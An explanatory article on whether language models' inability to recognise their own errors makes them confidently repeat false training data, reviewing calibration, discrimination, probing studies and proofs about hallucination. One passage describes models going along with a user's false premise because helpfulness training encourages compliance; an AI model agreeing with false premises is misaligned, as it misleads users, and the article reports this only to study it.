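# Whether language models' failure to recognise their own errors leads them to repeat false training data with confidence

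## What is being claimed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. That text contains many false statements, such as outdated medical advice, urban legends and misremembered dates. People sometimes plant falsehoods in it to corrupt a model, which is known as data poisoning. The models produce false statements too, often in the same assured tone as true ones. Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination.

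Many people claim that language models absorb falsehoods, cannot tell that they are false, and so repeat them with confidence. This claim combines two explanations. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), one student says that people "keep repeating the wrong thing again and again" until ChatGPT starts to believe it and share it. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* attributes the danger of machine-written health claims to the models' fluency combined with their inability to verify what they produce.

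That sentence contains three propositions.

1. Language models cannot recognise their own errors.
2. False statements in training text lead models to give false answers with confidence.
3. Models give those false answers because they cannot recognise their errors.

Language models could fail to recognise their errors and also repeat false training data without the first causing the second. A model that internally separates true statements from false ones quite well could still repeat falsehoods it recognises, if training had taught it to answer every question confidently. The causal claim implies that if the training text stayed the same but the model became better at recognising errors, its false answers should become rarer or less confident. If they stayed just as common and as confident, the causal claim would be wrong, even if the model had both failed to recognise its errors and repeated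 false text.

A model can be said to recognise an error if something measurable about it differs between its right and wrong answers. That might be its stated confidence, the probabilities it computes, or the pattern of its internal activity, which researchers read with a simple classifier called a truth probe. This definition does not depend on whether a program has beliefs, or on whether the difference affects the answer.

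### How a statement gets into a model

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict a very large collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as approximating a probability distribution, in which the model should give high probability to the sort of text that appears in the collection and low probability to other sorts. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a penalty. The penalty is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual text.

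A web page might contain the false sentence "antibiotics cure the flu". If the model gives "flu" a probability of 0.1 after the first three words, the penalty is about 2.3. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the penalty drops to about 0.7. These penalties would be the same if the sentence were true, because the formula has no term for truth. A false sentence may still be harder to predict than a true one when it conflicts with a lot of other text, and that is almost the only way ordinary pretraining could favour the truth.

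Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for preferred ones. The model learns to follow instructions, to adopt a tone and, if its developers encourage it, to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Post-training can also discourage a falsehood that the base model picked up, such as a popular conspiracy theory.

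A model could avoid confidently repeating a false statement from its training data at two points. During training, it might process the statement without becoming more likely to assert it. When answering, it might recognise a falsehood it has already learned, and then correct it, hedge or abstain.

People who discuss the claim tend to conflate recognising falsehoods during training with recognising them when answering, but the difficulties are different. Early in pretraining, a model has almost nothing to judge a sentence against, so it could learn selectively only later, once it has absorbed enough to notice a contradiction. By the time it answers questions, it has learned a lot, but the falsehood may be part of what it learned. A check that draws on that learning could return the same wrong answer.

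A false sentence on a web page becomes a model's own error only when the model repeats it. Strictly, then, a failure to recognise its own errors happens when the model answers, and evidence of that failure does not directly show whether the model could have rejected the false sentence during training.

### Three meanings of "confident"

When a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which is KRAS G12C, a model might write "KRAS G12" and then give "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" a probability of 0.3 (these figures are invented). These probabilities are one measure of confidence, but they apply to wordings rather than meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris"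 are different strings with the same meaning, so a model can give each phrasing a low probability even when it consistently gives the same answer. They therefore sample several answers, group them by meaning, and measure how much the meanings differ.

Stated confidence is the text a model generates when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly certain". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as some reasoning, an answer, and a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes after them. That number need not match the probabilities the model computed while it wrote the answer.

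Confidence can also mean tone, which is what most users encounter. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as confident whenever it does not explicitly express uncertainty. By that standard, "The target is KRAS G12D" is confident even if the model computed a probability of 0.3 for it. A model could therefore repeat a falsehood in a confident tone while assigning it a low probability. Whether that counts for or against the claim depends on whether "confidence" refers to tone or to probability.

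### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is only useful if it matches accuracy, a property called calibration. Without it, users might trust faulty answers or doubt good ones, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026). A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other percentages.

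Now suppose that a model gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Real models report more than one level of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

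$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. With only the 100 answers above, the error is 20 points. If we include another 100 answers given at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right, the gap for that group is 5 points and the overall error falls to 12.5 points.

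If the model gave each of the 100 answers a confidence of 70% instead of 90%, its calibration error would fall to zero, because 70% of the answers are right. It would be no better at spotting its mistakes, since the 30 wrong answers would have the same confidence as the 70 right ones. Wang and colleagues also observe that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives zero calibration error but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

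The missing property is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average level. Suppose a second model also answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. Its confidence is 95% on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which 13 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user who discards every answer below 50% removes 27 of the 30 errors while losing 13 correct answers. The first model's confidence gives the user no way to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

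A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and perfect separation scores 1. But a high AUROC can overstate how well a model recognises its own errors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a confidence score that depends only on how hard the question is. The score is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83, because harder questions get more wrong answers. It could warn a user that a topic is difficult, but it couldn't identify the wrong answer among several to the same question.

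The proposition about recognising errors is therefore mainly about discrimination, and a model that is overconfident on average might still discriminate well. But average measures of discrimination can mislead about the causal link. If the second model's three remaining errors, which it gave at 95%, are all false statements that it took from its training text and treats as true, then it looks good at recognising its errors on average but misses every error that the claim is about.

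### Where confident errors come from

A learned falsehood is a false statement that a model took from its training text and treats as true. One example from medicine is the belief that Black and white people have inherently different lungs. *The Case for Health Reparations* recounts how doctors came to "correct" for race in spirometry, the measurement of lung function, a practice rooted in attempts to prove that enslaved people in the American South were inferior. A belief with this history appears in many documents that look reputable. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, built their test questions around such misconceptions, and *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* lists lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function as subjects of such questions. A model that repeats one of these beliefs may be reproducing its training text faithfully.

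Confabulation is nearly the opposite of repeating false training data, because the model lacks the fact and makes up an answer. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, a model asked what sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even when the instructions are identical. The wrong answer need not appear anywhere in the training data. Kalai and colleagues give statistical reasons why such errors would occur even if the training text contained no errors. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes patient health information that cites articles and books that do not exist. These citations also look like confabulations.

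A model can also have the fact and fail to use it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate this kind of error from those a model makes because it lacks the answer. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, give the medical example "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so the request rests on a false premise. If a model matches the two names correctly when asked directly but still writes a paragraph explaining the safety difference, it has the relevant fact, and false training data isn't needed to explain the error. Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to the training that makes models helpful, since it encourages them to go along with requests.

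The last cause is false text that arrives with the question. Many systems use retrieval, fetching documents such as web pages for the model to use while it answers. If a fetched page gives the wrong dose of a drug, the answer may repeat it. The user may also supply the falsehood, for example by pasting in a hospital discharge note that contains an invented recommendation and asking for a plain-English explanation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. Removing the bad page should therefore remove its error, whereas a learned falsehood stays in the model and can surface in any conversation.

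Some real cases fit more than one category. The Tylenol request combines a false premise from the user with a failure to use knowledge. Old medical guidance also overlaps categories. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* lists obsolete knowledge and conflict with current clinical guidelines among the problems of dated training text. The old advice may have been correct when it was written, but the model has learned something that is now false and also lacks the newer fact. It seems fair to call that a borderline learned falsehood.

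Researchers' terminology makes it harder to separate learned falsehoods from other errors. *HalluLens* (2025) does not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, which would exclude learned falsehoods by definition. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) classify errors by whether the model has the right answer and how certain it is, and their class of errors made with certainty but without knowledge includes both memorised falsehoods and confident fabrications. "Confabulation" has two nearly opposite uses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they explicitly exclude consistent errors that come from false training data. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that survive every rephrasing of the question, which would include a well-learned falsehood.

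Asking the same question again is a useful first test of whether a model lacks a fact or has learned a false one. If the wrong answer changes between attempts, that suggests a gap, and if rephrasing the question produces the right answer, the model had learned the fact. But a consistent wrong answer is ambiguous, because a model can also fill a gap the same way every time. Resolving the ambiguity requires checking the training text. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether that text contained the correct fact, a false or out-of-context one, or neither. Finding the falsehood there shows only that the model could have learned it from that text, and most companies do not publish their training data.

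## Can language models tell when they are wrong?

Language models can often tell when they are wrong, though much depends on how they are asked. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had models grade their own answers. They used four sizes of model, the largest with 52 billion weights. Nearly all the tests were on base models, so post-training could not have taught those models to sound sure.

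The researchers first gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The larger models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model only has to rank the options to do well on an ordinary multiple-choice question. To reject all of them, it has to judge each one on its own, which is closer to spotting an error.

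In the main experiment, a model answered an open-ended question. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They did this for trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and predicting the last word of a passage. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

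Without examples in the prompt, the ratings were badly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With twenty worked examples, they became well calibrated. The examples improved discrimination much less, so the model could already tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent and mainly needed to learn what the scale meant. This is enough to reject the claim that language models can never recognise their own errors.

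### What models report when someone asks

Chatbot users don't normally see the probabilities the model computes, but they can ask it how sure it is. The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats the model's stated confidence as the true test of its ability to judge itself, because other measures require an outside observer to infer the model's uncertainty.

The models of 2023 did badly on that test. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models for an answer and a confidence level on eight sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to law. Most of the confidence levels fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average calibration error was 52 points for GPT-3 and 18 points for the newer GPT-4. Discrimination improved much less, with an AUROC of 0.51 for GPT-3, barely above chance, and 0.63 for GPT-4.

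One of their results shows that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through a set of school maths problems, it got 93.6% of them right and reported 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was therefore only about 6 points, but its confidence would not have helped anyone find the wrong answers.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results in *Just Ask for Calibration*, which tested five chat models. On trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.024, compared with 0.078 when they asked the same question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the measure of confidence. On science exam questions, the error of its stated confidence was 0.201, but it fell to 0.056 when they asked for four guesses with a probability for each. They took this idea from psychology, where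 considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because GPT-4 did well on trivia and noticeably worse on most other things.

The confidence a model reports may only partly reflect its internal state. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models partly imitate how people talk about confidence, which would explain the round numbers. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They told models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Models stated higher confidence as the expert and lower confidence as the layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. So at least part of the stated confidence comes from the kind of speaker the model is imitating. It can't all be imitation, though, because it somewhat tracks accuracy.

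Later models do better but are still overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, while their average accuracy was 79%. The gap varied by task. The models were overconfident on logic problems from law school admission tests, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

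### Hard questions and the state of things in 2026

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It arises because confidence varies less than accuracy. If a model is about 85% sure of everything, it will be overconfident when it gets half the questions right and underconfident when it gets nearly all of them right.

Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from official US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a twenty-year margin, where the real chance was 92.0%.

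Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did far better at this. The correlation between their stated confidence and their real chance of being right averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But the improvement concerns a kind of difficulty that is visible in the question, since a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year margin. The wording of a history question gives no sign that the date the model is about to give is wrong.

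Humanity's Last Exam is a much harsher test. It consists of expert-level academic questions that have definite answers but that a quick web search won't resolve. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from Scale AI, a company that runs AI evaluations, dated 18 February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
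| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

The last column adds each model's accuracy to its calibration error. If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, which seems likely on a test this hard, the sum is roughly the model's average confidence. It lies between 80 and 96 for every model, whether the model got 4% of the questions right or 46%. The best models have much lower calibration errors than the worst, but most of that improvement could come from answering more questions correctly. There is little evidence here that better models express less confidence in their wrong answers.

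Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the exam's answer key. The same article reports an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's own team partly replicated the finding. A model that is confident and right would count as confidently wrong on those questions. Newer models also score higher. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the exam and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Higher accuracy shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence never changes, so these scores alone don't show whether the newer models recognise their errors any better.

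### What happens when a model looks again

Reporting 70% confidence in an answer and finding a mistake when rechecking it are different abilities. Correcting the mistake is harder than finding it, because the model also has to produce the right answer.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared how people and chatbots judged their own performance before and after a task. In their trivia study, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 questions, and each chatbot did the task 100 times. Each question asked whether some number was higher or lower than a given value. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 Major League season (the answer was 69). Participants predicted their total score beforehand, gave a confidence level for each answer, and estimated their score afterwards without being told how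 they had done.

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

Guessing at random would give a score of 11. Gemini scored below that but was more confident after the task than before it. Both Claude models' estimates of their own scores became more accurate after the task. Sonnet raised its estimate, which had been too low, and Haiku lowered its estimate, which had been too high. ChatGPT's estimate did not become more accurate, and neither did people's.

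The Pictionary study found the opposite. People and models guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches depicted. People got 12.4 right on average, and their estimates of their own scores became slightly more accurate with experience. ChatGPT-4 got 12.5 right, but its estimate rose from 13.2 before the task to 16.1 afterwards. Gemini predicted it would get 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4.

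Bittel wrote in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. This fits the Pictionary results, but the trivia results contradict it. The last column of the table also complicates the idea that people have a self-awareness that models lack, because on the trivia questions people's confidence did not help at all to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and three of the four chatbots did a little better.

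Answering questions may itself raise a model's confidence. Xu and colleagues gave models ten questions at a time. In one version, the model answered them and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only read the questions and estimated how many it could answer, then answered them in a separate request. For GPT-4o on chemistry questions written by experts, the calibration error was 30.6 points in the first version and 16.1 in the second. But for Claude 3 Sonnet on college biology, which was easy for it, separating the estimate from the answers raised the error from 7.9 points to 17.1. Even when the separation improves calibration, it doesn't help catch errors, because an estimate of "six out of ten" doesn't identify the four wrong answers.

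Asking a model to check more carefully may achieve little. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a podcast interview, Oppenheimer recalled asking a chatbot how to submit a paper to a journal. Its instructions included the wrong website and might have been right a decade earlier. He has also told chatbots to double-check and make sure they were confident. They replied that they had, but their answers were still wrong. These are anecdotes, but the journal instructions illustrate an error that more checking might not fix. If the model learned the outdated procedure, it will rely on that procedure again when it checks.

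Rechecking seems to help more when the model can compare its answer with alternatives. Kadavath and colleagues generated five answers to each question, showed them all to the model, and asked whether a particular one was true. This significantly improved its judgements on short-answer questions, but helped less with long answers such as computer programs. For example, a model asked whether James Monroe was the third president might wrongly say yes. If it also sees that two of the five answers were "Thomas Jefferson", it has evidence against Monroe.

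### Are other people's errors easier to spot?

People often find it easier to catch mistakes in someone else's work than in their own. If models are similar, it could help to have them review their answers as if someone else had written them. Xiong and colleagues tried this by generating an answer in one chat and asking in another whether it was correct. Of the prompting methods they compared, this one improved most consistently on just asking GPT-4 for its confidence, but the gains in telling right answers from wrong ones were modest.

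Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily judge answers from smaller models. They suggest that a model's own wrong answers may lie close to the boundary of what it considers correct, or that it may be overconfident about them. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require models to have special difficulty with their own mistakes, is that small models make cruder mistakes that are easier for any model to detect. If authorship were what mattered, a small model should have particular trouble with small-model answers, and it did not. The researchers also note that a language model typically has no explicit way of distinguishing its own text from someone else's.

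Michael and colleagues found that their eleven models were also overconfident in answers from other sources. They showed the models answers written in advance, about half of them deliberately false, and asked how likely each one was to be correct. Models have some difficulty with plausible false statements in general, and their own errors are nearly always plausible, so they don't seem to have a special difficulty with their own errors.

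### Signals inside the model

A model's reported confidence might not accurately reflect the information it contains about whether its answer is correct. One way to check is to train a probe to detect that information directly in the model's internal activations.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question before it answers. They had the model answer each trivia question thirty times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict that share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the prediction separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. Although the researchers had trained it only on trivia, it also worked very well on arithmetic (0.93), but much less well on writing short programs (0.69) or completing passages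 (0.61).

An extra output that had learned only which questions are hard could still achieve a high AUROC. To test for this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each set of predictions was somewhat more accurate for the model it came from than for the other one. The models therefore had some self-knowledge, but the effect was small, and question difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the 0.86.

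The probabilities that a model computes while answering can also help show whether it is right, even when its stated confidence does not. For example, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their computed probabilities were above 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

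A language model that gives a wrong answer sometimes still has the right one inside it. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can decode the activity partway through to see which words score highest at that point. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with small models from three families, most with between 1 and 8 billion weights. They asked simple factual questions, such as where a person was born, and decoded the middle layers just before the model began its answer. They then checked whether the first token of the correct answer scored higher in those layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces.

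In a substantial share of the failures, according to Ruscio and Thompson, the correct token had support, but a different token had more and won in the final layer. Sometimes this was partly because the competing token was more common and so began with an advantage. When they raised the correct token's support to the level typical of correct answers, it won in the majority of failures in most of the models.

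The experiment shows that a model sometimes has the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. It doesn't show that the model can recognise the error. The researchers knew the right answer and looked for it, but a model answering a question isn't told the answer. Being able to decode "Lyon" from its middle layers does not mean that anything in the model flags "Paris" as a mistake. Most of the full answers were also still wrong after the intervention, because a correct first token doesn't guarantee the rest.

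### Which errors get caught

How well a model's errors can be detected depends heavily on the kind of error. The best evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 each question five times and used the level of agreement among its answers as its confidence. On school maths problems, this raised the AUROC to 0.93, from 0.55 for the confidence the model stated. Arithmetic slips tend to produce a different answer each time, while correct reasoning keeps producing the same one. On professional law questions, agreement raised the AUROC only from 0.52 to 0.66. The average AUROC for agreement across five subjects was 0.73.

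This method can fail when a model has learned a falsehood. If the claim that people use only 10% of their brains appears thousands of times in its training data, the model may give that answer in all five attempts, and its measured confidence would then be 100%.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the closest these general studies come to testing learned falsehoods. Tian and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was much less well calibrated on TruthfulQA than on ordinary trivia. Across the five chat models, calibration errors ranged from 0.024 to 0.072 on trivia and from 0.345 to 0.440 on TruthfulQA. GPT-4's error rose from 0.024 to 0.350. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses reduced its error on TruthfulQA to 0.198, still about eight times its error on trivia.

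This is roughly what one would expect if models fail to recognise the falsehoods they have learned. But calibration error can also grow because accuracy drops while confidence stays the same, which happens on any difficult test. Nobody checked whether the specific wrong answers appeared in the models' training text, and the models date from 2023.

Kadavath and colleagues also used TruthfulQA but got different results. In the multiple-choice version, which lists the true answer alongside popular false ones, their larger models were well calibrated. Perhaps this is because they tested base models rather than chat models. It may also be that a model can identify a misconception as doubtful when the true answer is listed beside it, but not when it has to produce an answer itself. Ordinary chatbot use resembles the second case, because people don't usually supply a list of options that includes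 the right answer.

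## Why are models confidently wrong even when their training text is correct?

A language model trained only on true statements would still write false ones. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove a version of this, and their proof shows how much error can arise without false data.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Because the answer kept changing, the model probably didn't know the date, rather than having learned a false one.

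### From writing to judging

A base model can avoid errors entirely. One that always writes "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that copies random passages from error-free training text. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimizes for. A proof that pretraining leads to errors therefore has to show that a model that predicts text well will also make errors.

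Kalai and colleagues take all the plausible things a model could write and divide them into valid outputs and errors. They then imagine a judging task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the true training text, the other half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one correctly. Any language model can do this without further training. If it gives a statement a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors, that counts as the label "valid". Otherwise it counts as "error". The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate, and it sets a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

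$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid outputs}}{\text{number of erroneous outputs}} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text.

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose there are 1,000 possible errors and the model labels one of them "valid", which means it writes that error with a probability above 1/1,000. The judging task includes the same error with a probability of 1/2,000, because errors make up half the task and each is equally likely to appear. So the model writes the error at least twice as often as the task includes it.

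The model can also label a true statement "error", which means that it gave the statement a probability below the cut-off. If the model is calibrated, it puts the same total probability below the cut-off as real text does. Each true statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/1,000, so together they make up little of that total, and the rest must be on falsehoods. The fraction in the formula accounts for the true statements' small share.

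If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date "error". That label is wrong only for the real birthday, which makes up half the task, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

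A model that answered "I don't know" would make no errors here, and it wouldn't violate the bound. Its δ would be close to 1, because it would give that answer far more often than the answer appears in the training text.

### How many birthdays a model should get wrong

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts. The 2025 paper extends this result to cover questions and abstentions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

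The unavoidable errors concern birthdays that the model never read, not ones it read once and forgot. The number of birthdays mentioned only once is used to estimate how common the unread ones are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices concern a person who appears in no other notice, the chance that the next notice concerns somebody new is about 20%. A model can't do better than chance on those new people. Its training could not have depended on dates it never saw, so the proof treats them as if someone drew them at random after training had finished.

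The exact bound subtracts some further terms, and one of them shrinks slowly as the training set grows:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} \;-\; \frac{2}{\text{number of wrong answers}} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

*N* is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate in the birthday case is about 19% with a billion examples, but only about 8% with a million. The bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it reads, guesses evenly on the rest, and has an error rate roughly equal to the share of facts seen once.

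The theorem sets no minimum error rate for facts that the training text repeats often, and models rarely get country capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong. Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. They are among the best-known hallucinations, even though most articles and books appear in many places, such as library indexes and authors' web pages. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, suggests that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

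Counting letters is a clearer case of a model poorly suited to its task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It processes the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out and correctly counts one D.

### An error can sound more certain than it is

A base model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays gives each date only about a 0.3% chance. It will still write "born on 3 July" in the same confident tone as the obituaries it learned from. Kalai and Vempala point out that a sentence is unlikely to continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea" when the training text contains no such retractions.

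The proof derives the error rate from mistakes in a judging task, but it doesn't show that models err because they cannot recognise their errors. A model could be completely unable to pick out Kalai's birthday and still contain a clear signal that it is guessing. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, in which models could detect their own hallucinations, and they see no conflict with their theory. They would expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were to predict text accurately.

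### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

The bounds are informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be, because of the penalty that pretraining minimises. If δ is not zero, the average penalty could be lowered by multiplying the probability of every statement above the cut-off by some common factor and then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Training tends to make improvements of this kind, so it should leave little miscalibration. This is a weak form of calibration, as they acknowledge, because it concerns a single cut-off. A model that has learned nothing and gives every output the same probability would also meet it.

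In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. If we count just two outcomes, right and wrong, its average penalty is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. But the model can make that change only if it has some internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy improvements, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

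The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families, with between half a billion and about 70 billion weights. For each trivia or mathematics question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones.

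When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next. This fits the theory, because a model that still has to work through a problem can't predict its answer.

### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2023, which both Kalai papers reprint. They compare the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and much less well afterwards.

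Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same thing in other models. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Their theory still predicts calibration after training on example answers, which uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, but not after preference training, which uses a different objective. Across their experiments, post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

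Rewarding correct answers can have this effect too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on maths problems with a reward for each right answer. The model's average confidence on problems from a maths contest rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its reasoning became more accurate, but its calibration error, already large before this training, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

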